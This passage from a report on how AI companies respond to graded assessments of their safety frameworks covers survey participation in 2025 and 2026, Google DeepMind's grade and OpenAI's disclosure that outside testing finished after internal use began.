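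GovAI's researchers hoped that grading would encourage a race to the top, with companies trying to improve poor grades. There isn't much evidence yet that grades have led companies to improve their frameworks. In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised the level of security it recommends, but it hasn't credited any rater for the change, and its overall grade that July was still a C.

The companies have mostly responded by answering the institute's survey. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called it a win for transparency that five companies had done so for the December 2025 edition. The five that answered the 2026 survey were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai. xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not take part. None of the three companies compared here appears to have published a detailed reply to its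 scores.

In its disclosures for the 2026 index, OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing relates to its own use of a model. It acknowledged that the outside tests had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". This drew criticism, and the institute based one of its recommendations on it. Companies that disclosed nothing on the subject avoided that criticism, which gives them little reason to follow OpenAI's example.
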